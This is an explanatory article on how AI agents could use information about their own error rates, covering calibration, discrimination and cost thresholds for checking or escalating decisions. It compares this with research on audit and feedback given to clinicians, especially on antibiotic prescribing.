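# Does telling an AI system its error rates change how it acts?

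## Error rates, confidence and the decision to act

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools and making decisions along the way. Agents write software, answer customers and handle paperwork. Whoever runs an agent can measure its error rate, the share of cases of a stated kind that it gets wrong, and tell the agent the result. The agent might then check its work more often, decline some tasks (abstain), ask for help, or pass a decision to a person or a stronger system (escalate), or it might carry on as before. Researchers have begun to test which of these happens in language models, the systems behind most current agents. A much older and larger body of research covers the same question in doctors.

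An operator might use an agent to match supplier invoices to orders and approve the payments. If an auditor finds that the agent got 6% of last month's invoices wrong, the operator might add that figure to the agent's instructions. Whether the agent should then be more careful depends on how much harm a mistake does, how much work a check takes, and the agent's earlier estimate of its own accuracy.

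### Confidence in a single answer

The 6% describes a month of invoices. To decide what to do with a single invoice, the agent needs a probability for that invoice. Confidence is an estimate of the probability that one's own answer or attempt is right. Researchers can ask a language model for its confidence in words or numbers (stated confidence), read off the probability that the model assigns to its answer, or sample the answer many times and count how often the samples agree. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, found that on a multiple-choice exam in African languages, stated confidence matched actual accuracy less well than answer probabilities did, while in English it matched at least as well.

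A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its results, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Overconfidence, meaning average confidence above the success rate, is common. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them, and every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved.

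Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

A system can be well calibrated and have no discrimination, meaning that its confidence is no higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose two agents process the same ten invoices and make the same two mistakes.

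| Invoice | Result | Agent A's confidence | Agent B's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | right | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | right | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | wrong | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | right | 80% | 100% |
| 6 | right | 80% | 100% |
| 7 | wrong | 80% | 50% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 100% |
| 9 | right | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | right | 80% | 100% |

Both agents are right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 80%, and both are perfectly calibrated (B is right on all six invoices marked 100% and on half of the four marked 50%). But A's confidence doesn't help locate its two mistakes (AUROC 0.5), while B's narrows them down to the four invoices marked 50% (AUROC 0.875). *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes this as the difference between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are errors.

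An overall error rate is only an average. If an overconfident agent responds to it by lowering all its confidences by the same formula, it may become well calibrated but no better at separating good answers from bad, because the order of the answers stays the same. Grimbly let seven models answer only the African-language exam questions on which they were most confident. They could answer 7.6% of the questions while keeping their error rate no higher than in English. Recalibrating the models brought their confidence closer to their accuracy but did not change that share.

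Current models discriminate only moderately well between their correct and incorrect answers. In the studies of factual question-answering that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them. These figures are for models answering from memory, and an invoice agent that can consult an order database may well do better.

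A model that is calibrated on average can also make large errors that cancel out. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) inferred models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they handed decisions to a person. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was 80% overall, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But the model underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one group of loan applications, and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of online comments that it had to judge as toxic or not.

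### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong invoice costs $50, a check costs $5, and the check always catches the mistake. Call these costs L and C, and let p be the probability that the invoice is wrong. Letting it through costs p × L on average. Checking it costs C whatever happens. So the agent should check when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when

p > C/L.

Here the error threshold, C/L, is 10%, so the agent should act alone when its probability of being right is above 90%.

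With a 6% error rate, mistakes in a hundred unchecked invoices cost $300, while checking them all costs $500. The agent should therefore not check them, and it is right not to change its behavior when it learns the rate. At 12%, the mistakes cost $600, more than the checks, so an agent that can't tell which invoices are more likely to be wrong should check them all.

Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues (2021), in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*, trace the rule to a 1952 paper by Thompson on weather forecasts, in which protective action is worthwhile when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. Their survey of nearly 500 Texas firms shows how much thresholds vary between people with different costs. 19% of the firms said they would take active measures if told that the probability of a tornado was 25%, about half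 would at 50%, and 84% would at 100%.

Pauker and Kassirer published a medical version of the invoice rule in 1975. As *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) states it, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. In the invoice example, checking a wrong invoice gains $45 (the $50 saved minus the $5 check) and checking a correct one wastes $5, so the same formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 45/5), or 10%. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the thresholds doctors use in practice often differ a lot from the calculated ones, so the formula is a standard for judging decisions but a poor description of how people make them.

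DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost for an AI agent whose confidence is perfectly calibrated. They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's confidence raises the cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 7 points behaves as if the invoice threshold were 17% rather than 10%. If its true error rate is 12%, it estimates 5% and checks nothing.

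An error rate can help here. If the agent learns that the true figure is 12%, it should switch from checking no invoices to checking all of them. But if an agent estimated 2% and learns that the rate is 6%, its estimate has tripled and it still has no reason to act differently. An agent that was checking every invoice because it estimated 15% should stop when it learns that the rate is 6%. Doctors apply the same reasoning to laboratory tests. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a test is useful only if its result is likely to affect how the doctor manages the patient. So an experimenter who gives an agent its error rate and sees no change in behaviour has learned very little without knowing the threshold and which side of it the agent started on.

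The advice to check everything at 12% applies to an agent like A in the table, with the same confidence in every answer. A's error probability is 20% on each invoice, so it should check all ten, at a cost of $50, where letting them all through would cost $100. B needs to check only its four doubtful invoices. That costs $20 and catches both mistakes. The $30 difference is the value of B's discrimination. It also means that an average can do harm: if B took its 20% error rate as the probability for every invoice, it would check all ten and pay $30 more for the same result. (An operator can avoid some of this by splitting the error rate by type of case.)

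Assuming that a check always catches the mistake is optimistic. In 1976, Murphy extended Thompson's rule to protection that removes only part of the loss. If the check catches 80% of wrong invoices, it saves p × $40 on average instead of p × $50, and the threshold rises to 12.5%. The agent with the 12% error rate is then below the threshold and should leave its invoices unchecked after all.

If the agent hands an invoice over, the helper may get it wrong when the agent would have got it right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, accounts for this in the case of a small model that can pass its task to a larger one. Once the small model has finished and can only submit its answer or escalate, it should escalate if its probability of being right is below q − C/L, where q is the helper's probability of being right and C is now the cost of handing over. With a perfect helper, this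 threshold is again 90%. With a helper that is right 95% of the time, it is 85%, so the agent should escalate only invoices with an error probability above 15%. Shaikh assumes that the helper is equally reliable on easy and hard cases. Invoices that confuse the agent probably tend to confuse the helper too, in which case escalating is less useful than the formula suggests.

In all of these versions, the error rate is one of several inputs. If an operator supplies only the error rate, the agent has to estimate how much harm a mistake would do, how much effort a check would take and how reliable the check is.

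### From the figure to a better result

Even when the error rate ought to change the agent's behaviour, it can do so only through a chain of four links:

1. The agent receives the figure, which for a language model means that the figure is in the text it reads while working.
2. The figure alters the agent's estimate of its own accuracy.
3. The estimate alters the decision to act, check, decline or escalate.
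4. The new decision improves the result.

This condenses a sequence in *Clinical Performance Feedback Intervention Theory (CP-FIT)*, which Brown, Gude and colleagues (2019) based on 65 papers about feedback to health professionals. In their account, the recipient has to take in the feedback, understand it, accept it, form an intention and act on it, and the action has to improve patient care. Failure at any step makes the feedback less effective.

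In language models too, information about past errors may barely change confidence, and decisions can improve more than confidence does. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming jobs in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure, and kept the earlier jobs and their outcomes in view. GPT 4.1's estimate of its chances hardly moved. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimate only somewhat, but it cut the share of jobs it accepted to about half, which was the right share, and its profits rose. Its better decisions did not mean that it had become a much better judge of its own work, because it was still highly overconfident and no better at telling the jobs it could do from the others. Both models are long superseded. Across all the models in the experiment, decisions were roughly rational given the models' own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

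A changed decision can also make things worse. Suppose the invoice agent with the 6% error rate responds to that figure by checking half its invoices at random. For every hundred invoices, it spends $250 on checks and still lets through three mistakes, which cost another $150. The total is $400, compared with $300 before the feedback. An evaluation based on the number of checks would still count this change as a success.

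So the agent's estimate of its accuracy, its decisions and the results need separate measurements. Asking the agent how accurate it is gives only weak evidence about its estimate, since a model can repeat a number from its instructions without using it. Comparing what the agent does in similar cases with and without the figure gives evidence about its decisions. Measuring the result requires adding up the harm from the remaining mistakes and the time and effort spent on checks.

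### Telling, showing and training

An operator can tell an agent its error rate, show it a record of its past cases and their outcomes, or use those outcomes to train it. Evidence about one of these interventions does not necessarily apply to the others.

It takes one sentence to tell a model its error rate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did something similar by adding an accuracy figure to each case they gave a model, for example that 91% of loan applicants with a credit score above 700 had been successful. That figure is the accuracy of a simple rule the model could follow, and the model's own accuracy might be higher or lower.

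A record, like the one Barkan and colleagues kept in view, contains more than an error rate. An agent could learn from it that its mistakes cluster on invoices in foreign currencies, for example, which would improve its discrimination as well as its calibration. But short records are uninformative when mistakes are rare. An agent with a 6% error rate will get eight invoices in a row right 61% of the time, and an agent with a 12% error rate will do so 36% of the time. Eight correct invoices are therefore poor evidence about whether an agent's error rate is above or below a 10% threshold.

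Training on outcomes changes the model itself, so what it learns no longer depends on the text it reads. Shaikh instead leaves the working model unchanged and trains a separate estimator on past runs labeled as successes or failures. The estimator then uses signs of uncertainty during a new run to calculate a probability of success. Both approaches require collecting enough labeled cases to learn from, which is much more work than writing a sentence that tells the model its error rate.

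An error rate or performance record supplied in context lasts only as long as that context. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, starts with a fresh context, and only instruction files and saved notes carry knowledge between sessions. Developers who build their own agents on Claude can add similar storage, described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, but they have to implement it. Otherwise, an invoice agent that reads its error rate in one session may not have it in the next.

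### Why compare agents with clinicians

Clinicians are a useful comparison because they make consequential decisions under uncertainty, and researchers have tested the effect of giving them data on their own performance. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a systematic review updated in 2026, covers 292 randomised studies, most of them with physicians and many about prescribing or ordering tests. Nothing on that scale exists for language models. But the comparison is weak in several places. Most of these trials measured how often clinicians followed a recommended practice, which is related to an error rate but not the same. Clinicians also have reputations to protect and firm ideas about good care, and Brown and colleagues found that their beliefs and lack of time affect how they use feedback. Some dispute the data, sometimes rightly. A model has no reputation to protect and no crowded clinic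 to return to, so it may lack some of the obstacles clinicians face, along with some of their motives, such as the wish to keep up with respected colleagues. It also keeps nothing between sessions unless someone has arranged to store it, whereas a doctor can remember a bad report months later.

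## What changes when clinicians are told how they perform

Clinicians who receive data on their own performance usually improve a little. In Cochrane's review of audit and feedback, adherence to recommended practice typically rose by about 3 percentage points. About a quarter of the practices measured did not improve, while one Chinese programme cut antibiotic prescribing to children by 29 percentage points. Because results vary this much, anyone designing feedback needs to know how the successful programmes differ from the rest, as well as how large an effect to expect.

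### What the trials tested

In 1956 the US epidemiologist Paul Lembcke published an audit of major pelvic surgery. Ivers and Foy report in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (2025) that after surgeons in one hospital saw how they compared with each other, they performed fewer operations that were unjustified by his criteria. The share of unjustified operations is close to an error rate, which most later trials did not measure.

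To be included in the Cochrane review, a study had to assign clinicians to groups at random and give clinicians in at least one group, or their teams, measurements of their clinical performance over a set period. It also had to report an objective measure of what the clinicians did afterwards, so a survey of their intentions was not enough. Ivers (the review's lead author) and Foy distinguish this feedback from clinical decision support, such as a computer prompt about one patient during a visit. Feedback summarises a pattern of past care, and clinicians usually read it when no patient is in front of them. They therefore get something like the invoice agent's monthly 6%, rather than a probability for the case at hand.

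The review's 292 studies had 678 arms (groups of participants who all receive the same treatment). Physicians received the feedback in 237 of the studies (81%). The feedback targeted prescribing in 138 studies (47%) and test-ordering in 103 (35%). Only 26 of the 292 studies took place in low- or middle-income countries. Some clinicians got one report and others got one every month. The feedback came on paper, on a dashboard or in conversation, from researchers, supervisors or colleagues.

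Most of these studies combined feedback with other interventions. Clinicians in 377 arms (56%) also received education, and those in 100 arms (15%) received reminders. The reviewers identified 48 distinct techniques for changing behaviour, with an average of about five per arm. Programmes with more additional components tended to have larger effects, so the review's averages probably overstate the effect of giving clinicians only a performance figure.

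The reviewers judged 133 studies (46%) to have a low risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or conduct were unlikely to have distorted the results. They judged the risk to be high in 113 (39%) and unclear in 41 (14%). They rated the certainty of the evidence for the average effect as moderate.

Cochrane first published these results in March 2025 and reissued the review in 2026 with the same main figures. The analysis includes trials only up to June 2020, so it omits several large later ones.

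### Why the median is 2.7 points and the mean 6.2

Cochrane analyzed 558 yes-or-no measures of practice, such as whether a patient received a recommended test, from 177 studies that compared feedback with a control group. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points and the weighted mean was 6.2.

The median is the middle result when results are ranked by size, so a few very large successes barely affect it, though they raise the mean. If five programmes improve practice by 0, 1, 3, 8 and 19 points, the median is 3 and the mean is 6.2. Cochrane's mean also gives larger studies more weight, after adjusting for studies with several outcomes and for the tendency of patients of the same doctor to get similar care. If the larger studies happened to have larger effects, this weighting would widen the gap between the mean and the median.

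The ranges around the two averages also mean different things. The interquartile range around the median, 0.0 to 8.6 points, contains the middle half of the results, so a quarter were zero or negative and a quarter were above 8.6. The 95% confidence interval around the mean, 4.1 to 8.2 points, describes how precisely the reviewers know the average. Individual programmes vary far more than that, so the interval does not predict that a new programme will gain between 4 and 8 points.

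The median and interquartile range are more useful to a hospital planning a single programme. If its programme resembles those in the review, it has roughly even odds of gaining less than 3 points and about one chance in four of gaining nothing. These odds are rough because some studies contributed many measures and others only one. The mean is more useful to a health ministry that pays for fifty programmes, since the total benefit includes the few that do very well. For every 1,000 patients who should receive a treatment, the median corresponds to 27 more who get it and the mean to 62.

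Decades of additional trials have changed this picture little. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* reports that the first Cochrane review, in 2003, found a median improvement of 7 points in 47 studies. The median was 5 points in the 2006 review and 4.3 in the 2012 review. This decline may partly reflect changes in method, because for the latest version the reviewers extracted the data afresh and included every practice each study had targeted. Ivers and Foy report that effects have, if anything, grown slightly over the past decade. They also describe an analysis that added the trials in the 2012 review one at a time, in order of date. The estimated effect had settled by 2003, after only 30 trials. Researchers would therefore learn little from another trial comparing feedback with no feedback, and they have become more interested in which kinds of feedback work best.

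### Features that go with larger effects

Cochrane's reviewers used meta-regression, a statistical method that relates the size of each study's effect to the study's characteristics. Effects were larger where clinicians were performing poorly at the start, partly because they had more room to improve. Cochrane expresses the average effect as an odds ratio of 1.47, meaning that feedback multiplied the odds of the desired practice by about one and a half. That would take clinicians who start at 50% to about 60%, and those who start at 90% to 93%.

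After adjusting for starting performance and for the number of additional components, the reviewers found larger effects in programmes with these features:

- The data describe the recipient's own practice, and not just the team's.
- The report compares the recipient with top-performing peers or with a benchmark.
- A local champion takes part, someone with whom the recipient already has a relationship.
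- Delivery is interactive, for example a discussion, and not only a lecture or a written report.
- Someone helps the recipients to engage with the feedback (facilitation).
- The feedback comes with a plan of specific actions.

Ivers and Foy describe a trial in West Yorkshire, England, that combined such features. Researchers randomly assigned 144 general practices to packages of support for following guidelines. Every quarter, practices received a report that ranked their results against other practices and tracked them over time, with suggested strategies and a template for an action plan. They also got educational visits and software that searched their records for patients whose treatment needed review. High-risk prescribing, meaning prescriptions likely to cause serious side effects such as stomach bleeding, fell from 7.2% to 5.2%, a relative drop of more than a quarter. The package had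 no effect on targets that also required the patient's cooperation, such as diabetes control. The team later adapted the feedback component alone for opioid prescribing and sent it to 316 practices. Ivers and Foy credit it with reversing a rise in opioid prescribing, with 15,000 fewer patients receiving the drugs.

Cochrane found no significant effect of the number of measures in a report, of comparing recipients with the average of all their peers, or of involving recipients in writing the action plan. There may still be modest effects that the analysis could not detect. An average might plausibly be a poor comparator because many recipients learn that they are already better than average and may conclude that they can stop improving.

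Surprisingly, studies that delivered feedback repeatedly had smaller effects than studies that didn't. The 2012 review had found the opposite, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*. The design advice that Ivers and Foy pass on still includes giving feedback regularly.

Repetition probably doesn't make feedback worse. Repeating an automated mailing every quarter costs much less than repeating a visit from a respected colleague. If most of the repeated programmes were of a cheaper, less effective kind, they would show smaller effects even if every repetition helped. Some repeated programmes do well. In a French trial that Ivers and Foy describe, surgical departments in 40 hospitals either carried on as usual or received quarterly charts of their patients' outcomes over time. Trained members of the surgical team led meetings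 about the charts and drew up improvement plans. The risk of a major adverse event fell by 0.9 percentage points more in the hospitals with the charts. This is one of the few examples here in which researchers measured patients' outcomes as well as what clinicians did.

The same problem affects every feature in the list. Each trial assigns feedback at random, so its two groups should be alike in other respects, but the trials that had a local champion were not chosen at random. Programmes with champions may tend to run in hospitals whose managers already care about the problem, and the managers' interest might then produce the effect credited to the champion. Cochrane's reviewers adjusted for starting performance and the number of additional components, but they could not adjust for every such difference.

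Chance is a smaller problem. The reviewers chose nine characteristics to test. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole list, but it could reasonably explain a single odd result, such as the finding on repetition. The reviewers call these analyses exploratory and say their conclusions need confirmation.

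### Trials that vary one feature

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by giving everyone feedback and randomly varying one feature of it. According to Cochrane, trials of this kind support comparing recipients with their peers instead of giving no comparison, and making the most important problems easy to identify and act on. In its summary, Cochrane does not claim the same kind of support for local champions, interactive delivery or facilitation. The main evidence for those features comes from comparisons between trials.

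*Mailed Audit and Feedback for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Masucci, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest such trials, which was too recent for the review to include. Researchers randomly assigned 3,909 family physicians in Ontario, Canada, to receive a letter about their antibiotic prescribing and 970 to receive none. The letter showed the physician's prescribing rate for patients aged 65 and over next to other physicians' rates, with the 25th percentile as the target. It also gave the share of the physician's prescriptions that lasted more than seven days.

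The researchers varied two features of the letter independently, producing four versions. Some letters adjusted the comparison for differences in patients and practices, and some included an infographic on the harms of antibiotics. This factorial design tests each feature on all the physicians, grouping them first by whether their comparison was adjusted and then by whether their letter included the infographic.

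*Process evaluation of two large randomized controlled trials* (Shuldiner, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) reports that, over six months, physicians who got a letter wrote 56.0 antibiotic prescriptions per 1,000 visits, compared with 59.4 in the group without one, a relative reduction of 5% (95% confidence interval 4% to 6%). The results after twelve months were consistent with this. Some letters included an adjustment that let physicians compare themselves with colleagues who had similar patients. Neither this adjustment nor the other feature tested made a detectable difference. With nearly 4,000 physicians split between the versions, the trial would very likely have revealed an added effect anywhere near as large as that of the letter.

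The team ran a second trial at the same time, among Ontario physicians who had signed up for emailed performance reports. Some of them also received "viral prescription pads", which a doctor can use to explain to a patient with a viral infection why an antibiotic won't help. The pads made no detectable difference either. Practical support for action is associated with larger effects across trials, but this result shows that adding a feature from the list doesn't guarantee a larger effect in a particular trial.

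An earlier Ontario trial did find a difference between two letters. Schwartz and colleagues (2021) sent some physicians a letter about how often they started antibiotic treatment, sent others a letter about how long their treatments lasted, and sent a control group no letter. *Educational Interventions to Reduce Prescription and Dispensing of Antibiotics in Primary Care* gives the results as relative risks, where 0.92 means 8% fewer prescriptions.

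| Comparison | All antibiotic prescriptions | Prescriptions over seven days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter on starting treatment vs no letter | 0.96 (0.92 to 1.01) | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.03) |
| Letter on duration vs no letter | 0.95 (0.91 to 1.00) | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.97) |
| Letter on duration vs letter on starting treatment | 0.99 (0.96 to 1.02) | 0.94 (0.90 to 0.98) |

The bottom row compares the two letters directly. Physicians who read about duration wrote about 6% fewer long prescriptions than those who read about starting treatment (right-hand column). The two groups hardly differed in total prescriptions, which the letter on starting treatment targeted. One likely reason the duration letter did better is that shortening a course is easy once a doctor knows about the problem. In interviews after the later trials, many physicians told Shuldiner and colleagues that the data on duration were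 new to them and easy to act on.

In a trial reported in *An audit and feedback intervention for reducing antibiotic prescribing*, Young and colleagues (2016) sent some dentists graphs of their own antibiotic prescribing. According to *A Systematic Review of Dental Antibiotic Stewardship Interventions*, prescribing fell by 1.0 items per 100 treatment claims among dentists who got feedback and by 0.4 among those who didn't, a difference of 5.7%. Neither adding the local health board's prescribing rate to the graph nor sending the feedback three times instead of twice increased the effect.

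The result on repetition is more informative than the association across trials, because dentists were randomly assigned to receive the third report. It suggests that a third report adds little, and gives no reason to think that it does harm. The result on comparison seems to conflict with Cochrane's conclusion that peer comparison works better than no comparison. This may be because the trial compared dentists with their health board's rate, which is a local average, and Cochrane found no effect across trials for comparison with averages. Comparison with the best dentists might have worked better, but this trial did not test it.

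We can learn little about a single feature, even from a randomised comparison, if the groups differ in several ways. In a trial at eight rural hospitals in Kenya, both groups received feedback and guidelines. One group received the feedback face to face and also had supervision and a local facilitator. The other received it in writing and had less intensive training. Ivers and Foy report that after 18 months, 91.9% of children who needed a first high dose of the malaria drug quinine got it in the intensive group, compared with 66.7% in the other. This large difference is good evidence that the package as a whole worked, but we can't know how much of it came from giving feedback in person instead of in writing.

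### How much results vary within antibiotic prescribing

Antibiotic prescribing is the best example of how much the effect of feedback varies, because so many trials have studied it. Xu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, combined 56 trials from a search that ran to May 2024, almost four years past Cochrane's cut-off. Feedback reduced total antibiotic prescribing by 11% (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%) in the 21 trials that measured it. It reduced unnecessary treatment by 23% in 16 trials, the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics by 17% in 17 trials, and overlong courses by 13% in 4 trials.

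These are relative reductions, so they are not directly comparable with Cochrane's percentage points. The results also varied a lot between trials. For total volume, about 97% of that variation reflected real differences between the trials rather than chance, so the average reduction of 11% is a poor prediction for any particular programme.

Two Swiss trials found no benefit from feedback that appears quite well designed. *Personalized prescription feedback to reduce antibiotic overuse in primary care* (Hemkens, Saccilotto and colleagues, 2016) describes a nationwide trial with 2,900 physicians who had high prescribing rates. The feedback group received personal figures every quarter for two years. Healio's *Routine feedback does not improve antibiotic use* (2017) reported that the feedback did not reduce their antibiotic use.

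After working with aggregated insurance claims, the researchers still considered the approach promising and tried again with patient-level records from Switzerland's three largest health insurers, as they explain in *Antibiotic prescription monitoring and feedback in primary care in Switzerland*. They randomised 3,426 physicians from the three-quarters who prescribed the most, so there should have been room for improvement. Half received treatment guidelines and information on antibiotic resistance in their region, followed by quarterly feedback for two years. The other half received nothing and did not know about the study. Aghlmandi and colleagues again found no reduction in prescribing in the second year, according to AMR Insights' *Effect of Antibiotic Prescription Audit and Feedback on Antibiotic Prescribing* (2023).

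The reason a letter worked in Ontario but two years of reports failed in Switzerland is unclear. The Swiss feedback had several of the features on Cochrane's list, including individual data and a comparison with peers. But Ontario's letter set the lowest-prescribing quarter as its target and included the data on duration that physicians found easy to act on. The patients and health systems also differed. Without a trial that varies these factors separately, any explanation is a guess. The Swiss results do show that accurate, personal and repeated information can fail to change clinicians' behaviour.

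A trial in 25 primary care hospitals in rural China was at the other extreme. It tested a programme to reduce antibiotic prescribing for children with nose and throat infections, which rarely need antibiotics. Doctors received guidelines and training, and caregivers received a short briefing. At monthly meetings, colleagues reviewed each doctor's prescribing rate, and the doctors in the top 10% had to explain why they had not followed the guidelines. Ivers and Foy report that within six months, the share of these children prescribed antibiotics fell from 82% to 40% in the hospitals with the programme and from 75% to 70% in the others. After adjustment for starting rates and other differences, the programme's effect was the 29-point reduction mentioned earlier.

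This programme differed from the Swiss mailings in several ways. Prescribing rates were very high at the start, so there was plenty of room to improve. The doctors heard their rates from colleagues in a meeting, and those with the highest rates had to justify them, which is different from just learning a number. Families also learned why an antibiotic might be unnecessary, which may have made it easier for doctors to refuse one. The trial's design makes it impossible to tell how much each difference contributed.

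A small effect can still be worthwhile if the feedback is cheap. Masucci and colleagues calculated that the Ontario letter cost 5.50 Canadian dollars per physician and prevented about 3 prescriptions per 1,000 patients. They estimated that it saved the health system $8.82 for every dollar spent, with an uncertainty interval from $1.32 to $22.56. The benefit to patients is less certain, because the researchers could not tell which of the prevented prescriptions would have been unnecessary. Earlier research suggests that about a quarter of antibiotic prescriptions in Ontario primary care are unnecessary. If the letter had cut those by 23%, the average that Xu and colleagues found, and had not affected the others, total prescribing would have fallen by a little under 6%. The actual fall was 5%, which is at least consistent with physicians cutting unnecessary prescriptions rather than needed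 ones.

The opposite risk is that some patients went without an antibiotic they needed. Masucci and colleagues checked for this by adding up the cost of hospital stays for serious bacterial infections, and found no sign of an increase. But the test was weak because such stays are rare and expensive. The 95% confidence interval ran from a saving of $10,476 per physician to an extra cost of $9,669, while the estimated net saving from the programme overall was only $43.

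## Why feedback often leaves clinicians' practice unchanged

For two years, the Swiss physicians received accurate figures about their own prescribing, and they went on prescribing as before. Researchers have three main theories about why this happens. Control theory concerns the gap between people's performance and their standards. Feedback Intervention Theory concerns what feedback makes people pay attention to. Clinical Performance Feedback Intervention Theory describes the steps between measuring care and improving it, any of which can fail.

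### Control theory

According to control theory, which Carver and Scheier set out for psychologists in 1982, people compare their performance with a standard, act if they fall short, and stop when the gap has closed. A doctor who aims to test the kidneys of 90% of her diabetic patients, and believes that she does, has no reason to change anything. If feedback shows that the true figure is 60%, she can close the 30-point gap by ordering more tests. But she can also get rid of it by deciding that 60% is good enough or that the data are wrong, and if she thinks she can't close the gap, she may give up.

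*Health professionals' perceptions about their clinical performance* (Gude, Roos-Blom and colleagues, 2018) tested the theory on 72 doctors, nurses and managers from 21 Dutch intensive care units. Participants were asked about four measures of pain management, such as how often staff measured a patient's pain at least once in a shift. For each measure, they estimated their unit's score, named the score they would consider good, and said whether they would act to improve. They then saw the real score, along with the scores of other units, and answered again. With 72 participants and four measures, the study had 288 cases.

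Participants overestimated their units' scores by 23 points on average. Before the feedback, they wanted to improve in 92% of the cases where they saw a gap and in 47% of those where they saw none. According to control theory, people want to improve when they see a gap and not otherwise. Participants' intentions fitted this in 82% of cases, but that figure is less informative because always predicting that they wanted to improve would have been right in 80% of cases.

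Seeing the real scores changed participants' intentions in only 51 of the 288 cases, and 42 of those changes were in the direction the feedback recommended. Where a unit had room for improvement, the share of participants who intended to act rose from 82% to 92%. The feedback therefore corrected some badly mistaken beliefs but had little effect on intentions, mainly because most participants already wanted to do better.

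In 18 of the 217 cases with room for improvement, participants still didn't intend to act. They doubted the score in seven cases, thought the measure unimportant in six, found the benchmark unrealistic in three and thought improvement unfeasible in two. Some participants also lowered their standards. One measure was how often staff rechecked a patient's pain within an hour of an unacceptable pain score. Median performance on this measure was 13%, and participants' median target fell from 90% to 80% when they saw the results. But the share who intended to improve on it rose from 86% to 96%.

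The participants were probably unusually willing, since all of them belonged to quality improvement teams in units that had joined a trial, and saying yes on a screen takes no effort. In an earlier experiment in cardiac rehabilitation, professionals ignored about a third of the recommendations to improve. Even so, Gude and colleagues make a reasonable case that feedback programmes produce good intentions more easily than they turn them into changed practice.

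### Feedback Intervention Theory

Feedback can also make performance worse. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 comparisons, with 23,663 observations, from research on feedback in general rather than feedback to clinicians. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with feedback did better than about 66% of people without it. But performance fell in more than a third of the comparisons.

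Chance does not explain so many declines. The comparisons averaged 39 observations each. If they had all been that size, with the same true effect of 0.41, only about one in ten would have come out negative. The true effect must therefore vary a lot between situations, and it is probably harmful in some of them.

The theory assumes that attention is limited, so people act on a gap between their performance and a standard only if they attend to it, and feedback changes what they attend to. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* distinguishes three levels of attention: the details of how to do the task, the motivation to do it, and matters beyond the task, including the self. A surgeon who reads that 8% of her patients developed wound infections might think about when she gives antibiotics before an operation. Or she might wonder whether she is a bad surgeon and whether her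 colleagues have seen the figure. On this theory, feedback becomes less effective as attention moves from the task towards the self, because worrying about oneself takes attention away from the task and provokes emotions that interfere with it.

Kluger and DeNisi's *Feedback Interventions* reports several findings consistent with this explanation. Feedback that included praise or destructive criticism, both likely to draw attention to the self, was associated with smaller gains than feedback without them. On average, it made no difference whether the feedback was positive or negative. Feedback helped more on simple or familiar tasks, so the people who probably needed it most benefited least. It also helped more when combined with goals, which may keep attention on the task. These findings come from comparisons between studies, so they have the same weakness as Cochrane's list of successful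 features.

The theory fits the evidence on clinicians less well. It implies that comparing people with others should weaken feedback, because the comparison draws their attention to themselves. But Brown and colleagues found in their review that comparisons helped clinicians interpret their results and made them want to outdo their peers. According to Cochrane, the trials that varied only the comparison also support including one. Brown's team found that clinicians often had strong emotional reactions to feedback, but no reliable evidence that these reactions directly affected what happened next.

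### From measurement to better care

Clinical Performance Feedback Intervention Theory is much more detailed. Brown and colleagues built it from interviews and observations in 73 feedback programmes, and describe a cycle that starts with choosing what to measure, before any clinician has seen a figure. In a Danish diabetes programme, many participants felt that diabetes was already getting plenty of attention, and that high blood pressure and chronic lung disease needed it more.

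Next, someone has to collect and analyse the data. *A multifaceted feedback strategy alone does not improve the adherence* (de Vos, van der Veer and colleagues, 2015), another trial in Dutch intensive care, excluded six of its 30 units from the analysis because they did not supply valid data throughout. Staff in units without a suitable computer system had to write down the numbers of beds and nurses three times a day.

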